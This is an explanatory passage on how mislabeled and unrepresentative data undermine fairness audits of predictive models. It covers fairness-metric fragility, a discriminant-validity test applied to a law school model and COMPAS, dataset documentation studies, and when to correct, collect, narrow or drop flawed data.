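Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, the records show 100 people who would repay, and the model rejects 10 of them. The false negative rate, the share of good applicants the model rejects, is 10% in both groups, and the lender announces that the gap is less than 5 percentage points. If six rejected people in one group were recorded as bad risks but would have repaid, that group's rate is actually 16/106, or 15.1%. Six wrong labels out of 2,000 could therefore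 be enough to make the lender's claim false. If 50 labels in each group could be wrong, the true rate in either group could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that does such calculations for many fairness measures and kinds of distortion. The researchers first checked how common three distortions are in 14 datasets used to test fairness methods. Labels that stand in for something else affected 69% of the datasets, and selection bias affected 85%. The third distortion, also found in 85%, arises when an organization's other policies influence the outcome. For instance, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause more people in that group to default, then treat those defaults as a reason to refuse them loans. Every dataset had at least one of these distortions, and about 60% had all three.

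The researchers then trained models to satisfy various fairness measures on these datasets and calculated how unfair the models could really be. On a widely used income dataset, they trained a model to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the gap in error rates could be the maximum possible.

The most robust measure was *demographic parity*, which only requires the model to approve the same share of each group. It doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so wrong labels can't affect it. The most fragile was *predictive parity*, which requires that approved people from different groups be equally likely to succeed. Robustness alone isn't a good reason to choose a measure, because even an accurate measurement of demographic parity doesn't show whether a model rejects a larger share of qualified people in one group than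 in another.

These results are worst cases, in which the wrong labels belong to the people whose mislabeling would distort the conclusion most. Real errors rarely follow that pattern. An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but Fawkes and colleagues show that this is risky, using data on COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to predict reoffending. They assumed that nobody was falsely recorded as reoffending. When they also assumed that, within each group, a reoffender's chance of being caught did not depend on their other characteristics, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value, even though they had added no data. The very different arrest rates in Memphis and Nashville suggest that the chance of being caught depends on where someone lives, which would make the second assumption wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few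 assumptions as possible, so that readers can see how much of a precise result comes from the assumptions added later.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Analysts can also check whether an algorithm predicts something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* compares how well a score predicts a permitted proxy, such as grades, with how well it predicts a forbidden one, such as race. The test doesn't require measuring the real target, but it assumes the permitted proxy reflects that target better than the forbidden one does.

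The analyst first uses a separate set of people to convert the score into a probability for each outcome. For example, a score designed to predict grades is also converted into the best forecast of race it can provide. For each person, the analyst then measures how far each forecast was from the truth. The algorithm passes if it predicts the forbidden outcome (here, race) worse than the permitted one (grades) by more than chance would explain. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

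One of the paper's examples is a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-average first-year grades. The permitted proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was predicted less accurately than all three proxies for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was predicted more accurately than all three for 91%.

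That 91% is less damning than it sounds, because 93% of the students in the data were White. A score with no information about the students could give each of them a 93% chance of being White and be nearly right for almost everyone. For an outcome that half the students have, such as above-average grades, it could do no better than 50%. The score would therefore appear to predict race better than grades, and it would fail the test. According to the paper, its conversion step prevents differences in how common each outcome is from affecting the comparison. The step puts the forecasts on a common scale, but a very common or very rare outcome is still easier to guess.

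The same paper contains better evidence against the model. If one White and one non-White student are picked at random, the model gives the White student the higher score 89% of the time. If one student with above-average first-year grades and one with below-average grades are picked, it gives the student with better grades the higher score only 63% of the time. This comparison doesn't depend on how many students are White, so the concern about race is justified. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed the test, even though its scores were less closely correlated with race than with any of the three permitted outcomes. That failure may be largely due to the base rate.

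The paper also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permitted proxy. The score didn't pass for being under 25 or for being Black. Only about a fifth of defendants were under 25, so the base rate may again have affected the age result. The race result is easier to interpret because roughly half the defendants were Black and nearly half were re-arrested. It narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025. Even a clear pass on race would have shown only that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race, and re-arrest is itself a doubtful measure of crime.

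When a model fails a test, the paper recommends testing the same model on more data. If it fails again, developers should try predicting a different target and ask whether the task is suitable for prediction at all. They shouldn't keep adjusting the model until it passes, because with enough attempts one version may pass by luck.

### What datasheets record

All these methods need facts about how a dataset was made, such as who had a chance of being included and how often the instrument is wrong. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the creators of every dataset record these facts in a datasheet, as makers of electronic components do. In it, they explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and who maintains it. They also record details such as how they validated their measurements, whether they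 kept the raw data, and which tasks, if any, the dataset should not be used for.

An honest datasheet may reveal that a dataset lacks construct validity, though Gebru and colleagues don't present datasheets as proof of validity. For instance, a hospital's datasheet could state that "need" means last year's costs, and a reader could see the problem without any statistics. But a dataset's creators can't foresee every use or record a distortion they don't know about. Writing a datasheet also takes time and may expose a company to legal risks.

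Dataset documentation often omits the most useful information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Of these pages, 95 described tasks for which people had already used the data, but only 39 explained how the data had been sampled, cleaned or labeled, 19 gave the period of collection, and 2 mentioned uses to avoid. The website's own form made a big difference to what the pages included. At least 92% of the pages on two of the sites linked to papers that had used the dataset, while none did on the other two.

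Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Only 30.9% had any text in their documentation file, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded documented datasets, 86% had every recommended section filled in, though a section counted as filled in even if it contained very little. The section on social impact, biases and limitations made up just 2.1% of the text in those 100 files. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found a much lower rate of documentation, with only 18% of 321 files identifying who had produced the original data.

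There is some evidence that good documentation helps its readers. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud while working with unfamiliar data for a facial recognition task. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those who didn't.

The people who write the documentation may not make the same connection. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues had 14 employees of a large technology company answer the datasheet questions about data they knew well. The participants didn't link the questions to harm that the data might cause. They focused more on whether a dataset was approved for use than on whether anyone should use it. The study wasn't designed to evaluate datasheets, and it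 gave participants all the questions at once, without the recommended guidance on when to answer each one. Neither study followed the engineers' later work, so it remains unclear how often a datasheet stops someone from using unsuitable data.

### Correct, collect, narrow or drop

An analyst who suspects a distortion should first find out whether it could change the decision. Suppose a region will open a clinic if more than 5% of its people have the disease in the 12% example. The true rate is between 7.4% and 20%, so the clinic should open whatever the exact figure is, and a better estimate would waste money. If the threshold were 15%, the true rate could be above or below it, so a better estimate could change the decision.

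Correcting the existing data is the cheapest option, and it makes sense when the error rates were measured in similar people and the decision depends on an average. If the region knows from a recent local study that its test catches 90% of cases and clears 95% of healthy people, it can use the corrected rate of 8.2% and not build the clinic. Sometimes the data already include a better variable, as when researchers replaced cost with chronic conditions in the hospital's risk score.

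If the region doesn't know the error rates, it can examine 500 people. An estimate of 8.2% with a typical error of one percentage point would settle whether it needs a clinic, and the examinations would cost far less than building an unnecessary one. New data are worth less if they come from the same flawed process. Another million screening tests wouldn't help, and neither would more job applicants rated by the same prejudiced assessors.

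When neither correction nor better data is possible, the analyst can narrow the claim to what the records support. The statement "12% tested positive" is true whatever the test's error rates. A police department can report recorded offenses instead of crime, and the Facebook survey tracked weekly changes in vaccination much better than the overall level. Narrowing helps only if the new claim is still useful for the decision. A court that wants to know whether a defendant is dangerous will probably read a forecast of re-arrest as an answer to that question, however carefully it is labeled.

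In such cases it may be best not to use the data for that purpose, especially if a mistake would seriously harm someone and nobody can say how large the distortion is. Even with the better of the two tests, 38% of the people flagged are healthy, which is acceptable if they then get a second test but not if they go straight to surgery.

However, someone still has to make the decision if the data is dropped. A court without a risk score must still decide whom to release, and judges make mistakes too. The analyst should therefore compare the flawed data with whatever people would use instead, as the trial in Dane County compared the score with the judges. If the alternative is worse, it can be reasonable to keep using the data for a limited purpose while collecting better measurements.
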